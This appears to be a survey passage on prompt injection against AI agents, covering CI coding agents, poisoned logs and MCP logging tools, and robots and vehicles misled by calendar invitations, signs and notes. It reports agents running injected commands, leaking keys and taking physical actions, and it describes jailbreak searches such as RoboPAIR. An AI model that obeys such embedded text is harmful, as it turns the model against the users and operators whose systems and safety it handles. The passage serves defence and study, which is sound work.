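The 2025 AIShellJack study put attack text in project rules files, which agents load as instructions, and its attacks on GitHub Copilot and Cursor succeeded up to 84% of the time. Text in an ordinary issue probably works less often. GitHub's researcher found that first attempts often failed and that an attacker had to adapt the wording, but attacks eventually worked on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. VS Code also set the models to give nearly the same output for the same input, so an attack that worked once was likely to work again.

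Newer tests of coding agents measured other outcomes. For example, Andrews tested web headers, and Zhang and colleagues tested emails that plant false memories. Neither repeated AIShellJack's attacks, so their results can't show how far its 84% success rate has fallen with newer models and stricter approval steps.

### Agents in build systems

A build system tests and packages software automatically. On GitHub Actions, a widely used one, a project's owner writes workflows that can start when a stranger opens an issue or proposes a change. Many projects now include an agent in these workflows to sort issues or review code, so a stranger can start the agent just by posting text.

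SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports on "Comment and Control", an attack that security engineer Aonan Guan published in April 2026 with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University. The attack worked on agents from three vendors.

| Agent | Attacker's text | What the attacker could do | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a proposed change | Run commands and obtain credentials | Anthropic rated it critical, blocked one tool and paid $100 |
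| Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | Obtain a complete access key | Google added protective instructions to the system prompt and paid $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Search for secrets and get past the network firewall | GitHub called it a known architectural limitation and paid $500 |

The Copilot attack needed a person to assign the issue to the agent, but the other two ran without any action by the victim. In all three, the stolen data left through GitHub, for instance as a finding in a security review. Blocking unfamiliar websites would not stop this, because the agent needs access to GitHub to deliver its work.

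The repairs were narrow. Google added instructions that work only if the model follows them, and it left the Gemini agent's tools unchanged. Anthropic removed one command from a review agent that had far more access than a review requires. Guan thinks an adapted attack would still work against Anthropic's agent, but he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix.

Microsoft (2026) found a related gap in Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code in GitHub workflows. The program could remove secrets from the environment of shell commands, but its file-reading tool had no such protection, so the agent could read the workflow's Anthropic key from a system file. Anthropic blocked access to such files in version 2.1.128. Microsoft started the research after seeing injection attempts in public projects.

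### The August 2026 disclosures

The company Novee presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that the researchers tested the vendors' own GitHub projects with the default settings. Customers who copied those settings may have had the same weaknesses. The CVE records for the Anthropic and Google flaws date from June and describe two quite different problems.

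CVE-2026-54316 is a data leak through Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. Claude Code could open any page there without asking the user. According to MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), Hugging Face counted the agent's requests for an attacker's files as downloads, so an injection could encode private data in which files the agent requested. The flaw has a severity of 6.0 out of 10, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163. Underhill describes a worse attack, in which a single GitHub issue let the researchers run code and steal GitHub and Anthropic keys. Anthropic released several patches before it assigned the CVE number, so the CVE record probably covers only part of the research.

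CVE-2026-12537, a vulnerability in Google's command-line coding agent Gemini CLI, has the maximum severity score of 10.0. When Gemini CLI ran in a build system, it automatically trusted the project folder and loaded the settings in it. If the workflow was reviewing a stranger's proposed change, the stranger had written those settings. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) explains that a malicious settings file could run code on the build machine before the sandbox started. The program around the model loaded the file, so the attacker didn't need to fool the model.

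Google's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), also describes a second flaw, which did depend on prompt injection. An owner could limit the agent to a short list of shell commands, but Gemini CLI ignored the list in the mode that skips approvals, so the agent could run any command. Version 0.39.1 enforces the list and requires the owner to mark a folder as trusted before the agent loads settings from it. These changes stopped some existing workflows from working properly. Owners whose workflows handle strangers' code still have to mark the folder as trusted, and Google advises them to secure the workflow first. Part of the protection therefore now depends on each owner reading that advice.

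In OpenAI's project, the weak point was AGENTS.md, the instruction file that Codex loads before a task. Underhill reports that one stage of the workflow could write to the file and a later stage would follow the instructions in it. OpenAI separated the stages in its own project and documented the file as untrusted input. The pattern is the same as in the code editors, except that the altered file held instructions for the model instead of commands for the editor.

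### The Cline release

An attacker has used a publishing key that a vulnerable build-system agent exposed. Cline is a coding agent that developers can install through npm, a public registry of software packages. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives the sequence:

- On 21 December 2025 Cline added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands.
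- On 1 January 2026 the researcher Adnan Khan reported that an issue's title could take over the agent. Cline did not act on the report.
- On 9 February Khan published the flaw. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began to replace its keys, but it deleted the wrong npm key and left the exposed one active.
- On 17 February somebody used that key to publish an altered version of Cline, which also installed the agent OpenClaw on users' machines. Cline replaced it after about eight hours.

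The workflow had no permission to change Cline's source code and no publishing key. However, it shared a cache of reusable files with the nightly workflow that published new versions. Code planted in the cache could run in the nightly workflow and steal its publishing keys. Cline concludes that giving the agent a shell was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

The damage was small because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the attacker changed nothing else in the package. Cline found no other unauthorised releases and no stolen user data. Cline's account shows how an attacker could have reached the key, but doesn't establish how the person who used it obtained it.

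### Containment and its gaps

Developers can keep injected commands away from their other files by running the agent on a separate machine or in a container, which isolates programs from the rest of the machine. GitHub recommends either a local container or Codespaces, its service for renting a machine in the cloud. The isolation has to cover every tool and begin before the agent loads any project file. According to VS Code's guide, the editor's sandbox covers only supported processes, and giving an agent a separate copy of the project doesn't restrict its access to the machine. Developers usually share the project folder between the container and the main machine, so a harmful file written inside the container can run outside it, as the Claude Code flaw showed.

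Keeping secrets out of the environment limits what an attacker can steal. An agent that sorts issues doesn't need a publishing key, and a separate program outside the sandbox can hold the key for the model. Cline no longer uses long-lived npm keys, and GitHub now certifies each release with a cryptographic record of the source code and workflow that produced it. This leaves no reusable key to steal, but an attacker who gets code into the release workflow could still publish through it, so Cline also removed the shared cache from every workflow that handles publishing credentials. These measures don't protect the source code, which the agent has to read and which may be confidential.

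Network restrictions can stop much of the theft, but the Copilot sandbox permits all outgoing connections by default, according to VS Code's guide. Even with restrictions on, the list of permitted sites is rarely empty, because builds often need to download packages and agents often need GitHub. The Hugging Face and Comment and Control cases show how an attacker can use those sites to receive data. Restrictions also don't stop an injection from deleting files or inserting a flaw into the code.

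Making the configuration read-only blocks the attack pattern behind the Copilot, Cursor and Kiro flaws. The restriction has to cover files that don't exist yet, other agents' settings, and the instruction files that agents load at startup. It also has to apply to shell commands. VS Code can ask for approval before supported edits to sensitive files, but according to its guide, this doesn't guarantee protection against changes made by commands. Even with complete coverage, an agent that fixes software has to edit programs and tests, which the developer or the build system will then run, so the tests need a sandbox too.

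A person can look for such changes before merging the agent's work into the main version of the project. The reviewer should compare the files themselves, since the agent's summary may omit something and VS Code's list of edits doesn't track every change made through commands. Small harmful changes are easy to miss in a large batch, and hidden text may not appear on the review page. Review also can't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending a message or leaking a key. The owner has to revoke a leaked key and then test that it no longer works. Cline introduced this test after its management page wrongly showed no active keys.

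## Logs and traces

A log is a program's running record of what it has done and what has gone wrong. Agent developers usually keep a fuller record, called a trace, with every prompt, tool call and result in order. The office assistant's table of pairs lists logs only as a sink, but they also become a source when someone asks an agent to read them.

### Copies with other readers

Suppose someone in finance asks the assistant to email the March budget to Dana. The trace may then contain the request, the budget, the text of the email and, if the developers were careless, the mail tool's access key. Only a few people can open the finance folder, but developers, support staff and often an outside monitoring company can read the trace, so the budget is exposed to more people even without an attack. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use MCP, lists logs as a route for data theft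 because an attacker who later gets into them can collect any secrets the agent wrote there.

### Logging tools on an attacker's server

An attacker can also supply the logging tool. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests a malicious MCP server that a user has connected alongside genuine ones. The server has a logging tool, and the poisoned description of another of its tools contains an instruction to log each task with it before answering. The attacker wants the user's request, the name of the server that handled it, that server's response and the agent's answer. The malicious server can't see the other servers' traffic, so it gets this data only if the agent copies it into the logging call.

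The researchers ran 555 tasks on five genuine servers, including GitHub's and PayPal's, with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5 couldn't make valid tool calls on two of the servers. In the other 18 combinations of model and server, the agent made the extra call in 63% to 100% of runs, and 77% to 96% of the fields it sent were accurate. The share of tasks completed changed by less than seven percentage points in 16 of these combinations, so users would have had little reason to suspect anything. All four models are old by late 2026.

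A logging call looks harmless because it doesn't delete or buy anything, its result doesn't appear in the answer, and many companies require records for audits. The poisoned descriptions exploited this. In one comparison on GPT-4o, a bare instruction to log worked in at most 12% of runs, while the best full version, which included an official-sounding reason, worked in 67%.

Filters also did poorly at separating malicious tool descriptions from genuine ones. One detector flagged 91 of 100 malicious descriptions but also 136 of 159 genuine ones, and another flagged none of the malicious ones. Hu and colleagues point out that ordinary tool descriptions, like malicious ones, tell an agent when and how to call a tool.

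*Lateral Data Exfiltration in MCP*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports similar results for an agent connected to several servers, one of them compromised. The agent called the compromised server's covert logging tool in 90.7% of 360 interactions, and the tool captured all banking operations that went through another server. The study concludes that an agent's data is only as confidential as its least secure server allows. This "weakest-link property" applies where the program lets the model put one server's data into a call to another. Hu and colleagues suggest that the program check for such transfers or ask the user before a secondary logging call, but tested neither measure.

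### How strangers write in a company's log

Ordinary software often records failed requests and malformed input word for word, because the exact text helps developers find the cause. This lets a stranger put text in a company's log without an account. Logs often include attempted usernames, requested web addresses, and the User-Agent header of a web request, which is supposed to name the visitor's browser but can contain any text.

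Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a flaw in the personal agent OpenClaw that let anyone who could reach an installation over the internet write nearly 14,800 characters into its log without signing in. OpenClaw may read that log when its user asks for help with a fault. The researchers couldn't reliably get the agent to follow instructions in the injected text. In their test, it identified the text and warned the user. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13.

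An agent that only explains log entries can still pass an attack on to a person. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes how a stranger's request header led Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for cloud customers, to include a phishing link in a log summary. Google stopped displaying clickable links in these summaries.

### Models that assess security logs

Some security teams use a model to sort or summarise their alerts, and the logs these teams work with contain a lot of text that attackers wrote. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, note that the same request can contain both an intrusion attempt and an instruction telling the model to overlook it.

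GPT-4o mini received synthetic log entries and had three tasks: classifying each entry, summarising it, and recommending a response. The model had no tools, so an attack could succeed only by distorting its answers. Each combination of task, defence and attack style included 120 malicious entries. The table shows the success rate of the most effective of the four attack styles for each task and defence.

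| Defence | Classifying | Summarising | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Tags around each field and a warning that the contents are untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Tags, warning and a keyword filter | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Tags, warning and a fixed set of answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

With no defences in place, the most effective attack on classification was a forged note from an administrator, and the most effective attack on summaries was a forged end to the log entry followed by a verdict. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never got a malicious entry classified as benign.

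Part of the gap between classifying and summarising comes from the scoring. An injection counted as successful against classification only if the label was "benign", while against summarisation it also counted if the summary left out the attack or played it down. In the 96% case, none of the summaries explicitly called the entry benign, so a program that checks summaries for that word would have missed every one. The omissions seem to result from the injections, because one injection style, which imitated encoded text, never succeeded against summaries. If the model often left out attacks on its own, that style would have scored above zero.

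Pandey and Bhujang consider the fixed set of answers their strongest defence because it had the lowest attack success rate averaged across all attack styles, 12% compared with 27% for no defence. But an attacker would choose the style that works best, and by that measure the keyword filter did about as well or better. The results cover only one small model and synthetic logs, which are cleaner than real ones.

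### Models that run the repair

A debugging agent reads logs to find a fault and may then run commands to fix it. For *LogJack*, Shah (2026) wrote 32 malicious log texts and 10 harmless ones across five kinds of cloud record: application logs, error reports, build output, records of account activity, and logs from small hosted programs. Eight models investigated each text five times under each of three system prompts. The test program intercepted the models' commands instead of running them.

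The first two results columns in the table are for a system prompt that let the agent investigate and fix problems. The last column is for a prompt that also told it to report its findings and not carry out any fixes.

| Model | Issued the injected command word for word | Issued any dangerous command | Issued the injected command when told not to fix anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
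| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The most effective texts looked like ordinary repair instructions and cited made-up company procedures. In all five runs, GPT-4o followed a text that cited a fake procedure but resisted one with an obvious override.

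The middle column of results includes commands the models came up with themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised an injection in 72% of runs and never issued the attacker's command, but in 19% of runs it issued some other dangerous command. It issued none on the harmless logs, so the injected text apparently still influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs (18%) as on malicious ones. Llama issued them on 44% of harmless logs, which makes it a risky debugging agent even without an attacker.

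Telling the agent not to fix anything nearly eliminated the attack for seven models, but not for Llama. This also means losing automatic repair. A company willing to accept that loss could instead remove the tools that make changes, so the defense wouldn't depend on the model obeying the instruction.

Microsoft's filter for incoming text caught one of the 32 malicious logs and Google's caught none, although both detected the same injections outside a log. Shah suggests that timestamps, service names and error codes make an injection look like routine technical text.

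### GhostJacking

In August 2026 the security startup Tenet demonstrated attacks through logs and error reports from three widely used services: Cloudflare, which protects websites and manages their domains; Datadog, which monitors software; and Sentry, which collects error reports. The table is based on SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* and SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. The last column gives the most direct remedy for each case.

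| Service | Source | Sink | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | A request that the firewall blocked and logged word for word | The agent changed the company's DNS records, which can redirect its web traffic and email | Keep DNS changes out of reach of an agent that reviews blocked requests |
| Datadog | A fake alert, sent with a key that companies often leave public | The agent ran the attacker's code, which stole cloud credentials | Require approval for commands and block unfamiliar network connections |
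| Sentry | A fake error report, sent with a public key | Sentry's own agent, Seer, repeated the fake repair advice, and a coding agent ran it | Treat Seer's advice as untrusted and require approval for commands |

In the Cloudflare case, the firewall worked as intended and blocked the stranger's request before it reached the website. But the log entry for the block contained the request's text, which reached the agent that way.

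Tenet's Cloudflare attack succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that never issued an injected command in LogJack. The two tests used different agent software and tasks. LogJack also used a fixed set of texts, whereas an attacker can keep rewriting a text until it works. In a separate lab test, Tenet had one AI session do this against another, using each refusal to improve the wording. LogJack's 0% therefore applies only to the 32 texts it tested, and the model can still be vulnerable to others.

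Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare setup that might be vulnerable. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) opens by claiming that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, but its figures, 42% for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog, are only the shares of these companies that use each product, with or without an agent.

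The services can't easily close the entry points. Sentry's key is public by design because customers' websites have to send error reports to Sentry from visitors' browsers. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that when Tenet disclosed an earlier version of the attack in June, Sentry called fixing the root cause "technically not defensible" and added a filter for one specific text.

Tenet therefore recommends controls on the agent, including human approval for every command and no outgoing connections by default. Tenet sells protection for agents, but these two measures don't require its products. Blocking outgoing connections would stop the downloads in the Datadog and Sentry attacks, but it might not stop the DNS change, which went through the agent's existing Cloudflare connection.

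### Keeping the evidence without feeding it to agents

Investigators need complete logs. In Log-To-Leak, the extra call appears in the record of tool calls even when the answer looks normal. *MCP-38* notes that each step of such a theft can look legitimate, so only the overall pattern reveals it. Existing traces often lack the detail needed to see that pattern. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a study in which agents' logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times.

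But a complete log also contains the attacker's text and the company's secrets. Hu and colleagues released their tasks and code but withheld the original traces because account data and error messages in them might expose credentials.

Redaction removes secrets before the program writes the log. It works well for access keys with a known format but poorly for a salary mentioned in an email, and investigators can't recover what it removes. Shah and Kathrotia propose storing fixed identifiers as keyed hashes, fingerprints that only someone with the key can compute. Investigators can then tell that two entries refer to the same item, although the log doesn't name it. Full text that investigators may need, such as tool arguments and transcripts, goes into a separate store that is encrypted or open to only a few people.

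Limiting the length of log fields gives an attacker less room. A User-Agent header doesn't have to hold 14,800 characters, and Eye Security recommended both limiting the length and cleaning the text. However, some of LogJack's texts were only a few lines long, so a limit short enough to stop them would also cut off many genuine error messages. A sensible compromise is to put a shortened copy in the log that agents read and the full text in the restricted store.

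The agent shouldn't be able to edit the record of its own actions. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the surrounding program writes each entry to a store that the agent can't change. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so later changes and deletions are detectable. An attacker could still flood the log or steer the agent into an action that the program doesn't record.

Agents that read logs should have no tools that change anything, and the restriction has to cover everything that acts on their output. Taking write access away from Seer wouldn't have stopped the Sentry attack, because a different agent ran the command. A read-only agent can still leak secrets it finds in a log if it can open web addresses or display images.

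Even with all those routes closed, the agent can still lead a person to ignore an intrusion, as in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment. They recommend that the model cite the fields behind any "benign" verdict, and that a person review that verdict before the team drops a serious alert. The reviewer should see the original entry as plain text next to the model's summary.

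## Robots, vehicles and connected devices

The door lock is the only sink in the office assistant's table that moves a physical object. When injected text reaches a sink like this, nobody can undo the result by restoring a backup or revoking a credential.

### Calendar invitations that opened windows

Connected home devices are the simplest case, because the model operates a window or a boiler like any other tool. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used calendar invitations to make Google's Gemini assistant turn on lights, start a boiler and open windows. The injected text was in the invitation's title, which Gemini read when the user asked about upcoming events.

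Gemini had a main model for planning and several specialised agents, including one for the calendar and one for home devices. Google allowed only the main model to start an agent, so the calendar agent couldn't open a window itself. But it passed the user's events back to the main model, including one whose title contained an instruction to act after the user's next reply. When the user said thanks, the main model called the home agent.

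Nassi and colleagues used only their own accounts and gave no success rates. The assistant ran on models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro, which are long out of date. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed, most of which were digital, as high to critical on a risk scale adapted from the car industry. They considered an open window more serious than a running boiler because a burglar could climb through the window.

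The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement that June, Google listed three kinds of defence: more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for injections. Once an attacker had fooled the model, only the confirmations would stop it from opening the window. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in the statement, although the researchers had sent it videos of them working.

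### From camera to motor

In a robot, several layers of software usually lie between the text and the movement.

| Layer | What it does | What injected text can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and microphone | Record the scene and any speech | Nothing, but the text gets in here |
| Planning model | Turns the user's command and the scene into steps | The goal, the object, the destination and the order of steps |
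| Skills | Carry out set actions, such as "pick up" or "go to" | Which skill runs and on what, but not which skills exist |
| Motor controller | Turns each skill into movements of joints or wheels | Nothing directly |
| Safety limits | Cap force and speed, prevent collisions, stop the machine | Nothing, if they run outside the model |

Text on a corridor sign might send an office delivery robot to the wrong room. The sign couldn't make the robot push against a person's leg harder than its motor controller allows. But the controller's limits wouldn't prevent the wrong delivery, because they restrict how the robot moves rather than what task it carries out. A robot can also do harm well within its force limits, for instance by gently handing a knife to a child.

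Google DeepMind (2025) lists collision avoidance, limits on contact force and stability control as classic safety measures, and says that its planning model can work with separate controllers that enforce them. Google DeepMind (2026) says that Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, still combines physical safety measures with safeguards in the AI. A February 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, incorporated rules on limiting force and on monitoring speed and distance from people (Autonomous Intelligence, *The Qualification Doesn’t Transfer*).

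Google's robot models are designed to stop work when they detect a person nearby, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model has to recognise the person, so text that confuses the model might also affect the stop. An emergency button that cuts power to the motors doesn't have this weakness because it works independently of the model.

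### Models that produce the movements themselves

Some robots have no fixed list of skills. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes two models, one that reasons about the scene and another, a vision-language-action model, that turns camera images and a command directly into robot movements.

In such models, the wording of the command influences every movement because the program queries the model repeatedly while the robot works. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a prompt that still looks like the user's real command and never mentions the attacker's goal, yet makes the robot complete a different task. A person or filter checking the command would see nothing wrong. The model also doesn't call named skills that a program could block, so any checks have to apply to the movements themselves. For example, a separate controller can cap force and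 speed.

### Attackers who talk to the robot

Early research on robots mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. RoboPAIR, from *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), used a method from chatbot testing to automate the search for commands that get past a robot's safeguards. One model writes a command and sends it to the robot's model, a third model scores the response from one to ten, and the first model uses the score to improve the command. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) notes that such searches need a lot of computation and considerable access to the target model. It also describes cases where a model refuses in words but still generates the harmful program for the robot to run.

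Anyone within earshot may be able to give a robot orders. *Skynet Starter Kit*, a conference talk by Qu from December 2025, presented an attack on humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree. With one spoken or typed sentence, the researchers got past the safeguards of the built-in agent and could then run commands on the robot's computer with full administrator rights. An attacker with those rights may be able to bypass the planning model and its skills, so the table of layers no longer applies.

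That month Qu also took over a Unitree humanoid in front of a reporter, and it rushed at the reporter swinging its fist. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) explains that the attack bypassed the official remote control and drove the motors directly, but doesn't specify whether the attack began with the language model. Unitree robots have also had ordinary security holes, including a Bluetooth flaw that let attackers control robots without injecting any text (OECD, *Unitree Robot Bluetooth Flaw Exposes Thousands to Remote Takeover*, 2025).

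Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, covers a demonstration called "Kinetic Prompt Injection" at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. According to the headline, a Unitree robot dog attacked a person after people just talked to it.

Researchers staged all these attacks. In their published experiments with signs, notes and calendar invitations, they don't document anyone using injected text to move a real victim's robot, vehicle or home device. Qiao mentions an out-of-control robot that injured a foot and another robot that ran into children at a Beijing conference, but links neither incident to an attack.

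### Signs in the camera's view

An attacker who can't speak to a machine may still be able to show it a sign. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), a paper from UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, tested this with printed or digitally added signs. It covered three tasks in which a vision-language model makes decisions for a vehicle: following a particular car from a drone, driving through traffic, and picking a roof for a drone's emergency landing.

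They used a second model to suggest wordings, then searched for the combination of words and colours that worked best across many images. The quantity they tried to maximise was the attack success rate:

ASR = (1/n) Σ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ]

Iᵢ is one of n camera images, π is the sign's words and colours, and g adds the sign to the image. The model f receives the altered image with the vehicle's usual prompt p. Each term in the sum is 1 if the model gives the attacker's chosen answer yᵢ, and 0 otherwise. A sign that scores well over many images doesn't depend on one exact camera angle.

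UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* reports attack success rates of up to 95.5% for tracking, 81.8% for driving and 68.1% for drone landing. A later version of the paper reports 72.8% for landing and an average of about 92% for tracking. The next table shows the averages on images that the researchers hadn't used to design the signs, which are closer to what an attacker would face.

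| Task | Images | GPT-4o without sign | GPT-4o with sign | InternVL2.5 8B without sign | InternVL2.5 8B with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a car | Simulated | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | Real road photographs | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Drone landing | Simulated | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |

The columns without a sign show how often the model gave the attacker's answer by mistake. InternVL did so in a third of the driving images, so the sign accounts for only part of its 51%. Both models date from 2024. The attacker knew the vehicle's prompt and could test signs on the same model beforehand.

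The wording of a sign mattered more than its colours. In drone-landing tests with GPT-4o, signs with well-chosen colours but poor wording succeeded 6% of the time, signs with good wording in plain colours 26%, and signs with good wording and well-chosen colours 73%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders might not understand a sign's instructions to the vehicle.

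Unlike the other attacks, the tracking attack used a false label instead of an order. Its sign identified a civilian car as a police car, and the model picked that car when asked to find a patrol car. A filter for commands would not catch such a label.

In the physical test, researchers put printed signs in front of a small robotic car in a university building, with a second vehicle blocking its way. They scored each model's decisions on photographs from the car's camera. GPT-4o wrongly chose to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the other vehicle, and 93% with a sign beside the path. InternVL's rate rose from 17% without a sign to 54% with one on the vehicle and 42% with one beside the path. One explanation generated by GPT-4o mentioned the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to go.

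In a flight simulator, the drone kept moving and taking new pictures. It always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when there was one. So the attack can last through a whole manoeuvre, although nobody has shown this with a real drone or a full-size car.

### Notes on a sorting table

Burbano and colleagues searched for the most effective signs, while Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 short notes themselves and tested them all in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. They photographed a real table with fruit, vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note, then asked a model to plan the movements of a robot arm. The correct plan put a fruit in the blue basket. The arm never moved, so the results cover only the planning.

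The August 2026 study had 5,670 trials, ten for each combination of three models, three table layouts, three versions of the command and 21 notes, one of which was harmless. The harmless note never caused the errors the attacks aimed for.

| Model | Mentioned the note | Obeyed it, if mentioned | Attack success rate | With a warning | With a second check | With text masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
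| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The third column is the product of the first two. For GPT-4o, 0.351 × 0.767 = 0.27. Gemini noticed notes more often than GPT-4o but followed a smaller share of them, so the two came out about equal. Qwen did better on both counts. The split between noticing and following relies on the explanation each model wrote with its plan, and a model may read a note without mentioning it.

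These averages include many notes that never worked, but an attacker would use the ones that worked best. Ordinary-looking labels failed every time. Averaged over the three models, a note worded as an operator's override succeeded in 80% of trials, and a simple ban on the correct basket succeeded in 67%. More detailed commands didn't help, either. The notes' success rate against Gemini rose from 21% with the least specific user command to 41% when the command spelled out the sorting rule, partly because notes that rewrote the rule began to work.

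All three defences left the results on tables with the harmless note unchanged, but each has a cost:

- **A warning** in the prompt to ignore text in the scene is the cheapest. GPT-4o still obeyed two of the notes every time when the command included the sorting rule.
- **A second check** has the same model compare the plan with the original command in a separate call. This adds a model call to every plan, and the checking model sees the note too.
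- **Masking** finds text in the image and covers it before the planning model sees it. It stopped every attack, but a robot that can't read labels is of little use for sorting medicines or finding a warehouse shelf.

The three models are old by late 2026, and the researchers didn't test notes designed to get around the defences.

### Several robots in one prompt

When one model plans for a whole team of robots, an injection meant for one robot may affect the others even if the robots exchange no messages. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, studied this in a simulated kitchen. Their system, LLaMAR, puts every robot's observations into one prompt and has GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, choose an action for each robot.

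The simulated robots had to put food in the fridge, while the injected text told them to break a mug and an egg. The robots couldn't read signs, so the researchers added the text directly to one robot's observations. The researchers treat the attack's success rates as an upper bound, since a real camera system might misread the text. Most conditions had only five runs.

| Robot with the injected text | How the program queries the model | Runs in which another robot joined in |
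|---|---|---|
| First of two | One call for all | 5 of 5, then 3 of 5 in a repeat |
| Second of two | One call for all | 0 of 5 |
| First of three | One call for all | 3 of 5 for each of the others |
| Last of three | One call for all | 0 of 5 |
| First of two | Separate calls | 0 of 5 |
| First of three | Separate calls | 0 of 5 |

Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the one-way spread to the order of the prompt, arguing that the model chooses the first robot's action before it reaches text in the second robot's observations. But a model reads the whole prompt before it writes any action, so this can't be the full explanation. The results also fit another explanation, that the model tends to give the extra job to a robot further down the list. When both robots had the injected text, the second carried out three times as many of the attacker's actions as the first.

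Separate calls probably stop most of the spread. It occurred in three of five runs with shared calls and none of five with separate calls, a difference that could be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.17), but with both sets of shared-call runs included, the count is eight of ten against none of five (p ≈ 0.007). Separate calls didn't protect the robot that had the text in its own observations, and the team still completed half of the attacker's two actions on average, down from 90%.

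The robots still shared a plan and a memory, and the researchers tried twelve texts designed to spread between robots through them. Eleven failed. The twelfth presented the attacker's action as a way to protect the food, and it made a second robot take that action in one of five runs. In four of the five, the second robot's written reasoning mentioned the false danger, but it kept putting food away correctly. Separate memories might prevent this, but the robots would lose some of the information they use to coordinate.

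In runs with two or three robots and shared calls, the robots often put all the food away and also broke both objects, so a check on whether they had finished their work would have missed the attack. Goals with several dependent steps were harder for the attacker to achieve. In tests with one robot, text in its observations led it to complete 63% of the attacker's two-step goal but only 15% of a four-step goal that involved a knife and a microwave.

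### False facts about the surroundings

Many planning models receive a text description of the scene instead of the camera image. Other software produces this text from the image, listing the objects, their positions and what the robot has done so far. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, tested an attack that falsifies a fact in the text, such as where an object is or whether a step has succeeded, so that the attacker's goal looks like the sensible next step. The attack doesn't change the user's command or add a new one.

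They ran the attack in three simulators with models from 2026, and counted only tasks that the robot completed correctly when nobody attacked it.

| Model | Plan adopted the attacker's goal | Robot achieved that goal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 79% | 46% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 97% | 48% |

Roughly half of the altered plans failed, for example because the robot couldn't reach an object or left out a necessary step. In two of the three simulators the robots also completed fewer than half of their ordinary tasks, so these failures may offer less protection as robots get better at carrying out plans.

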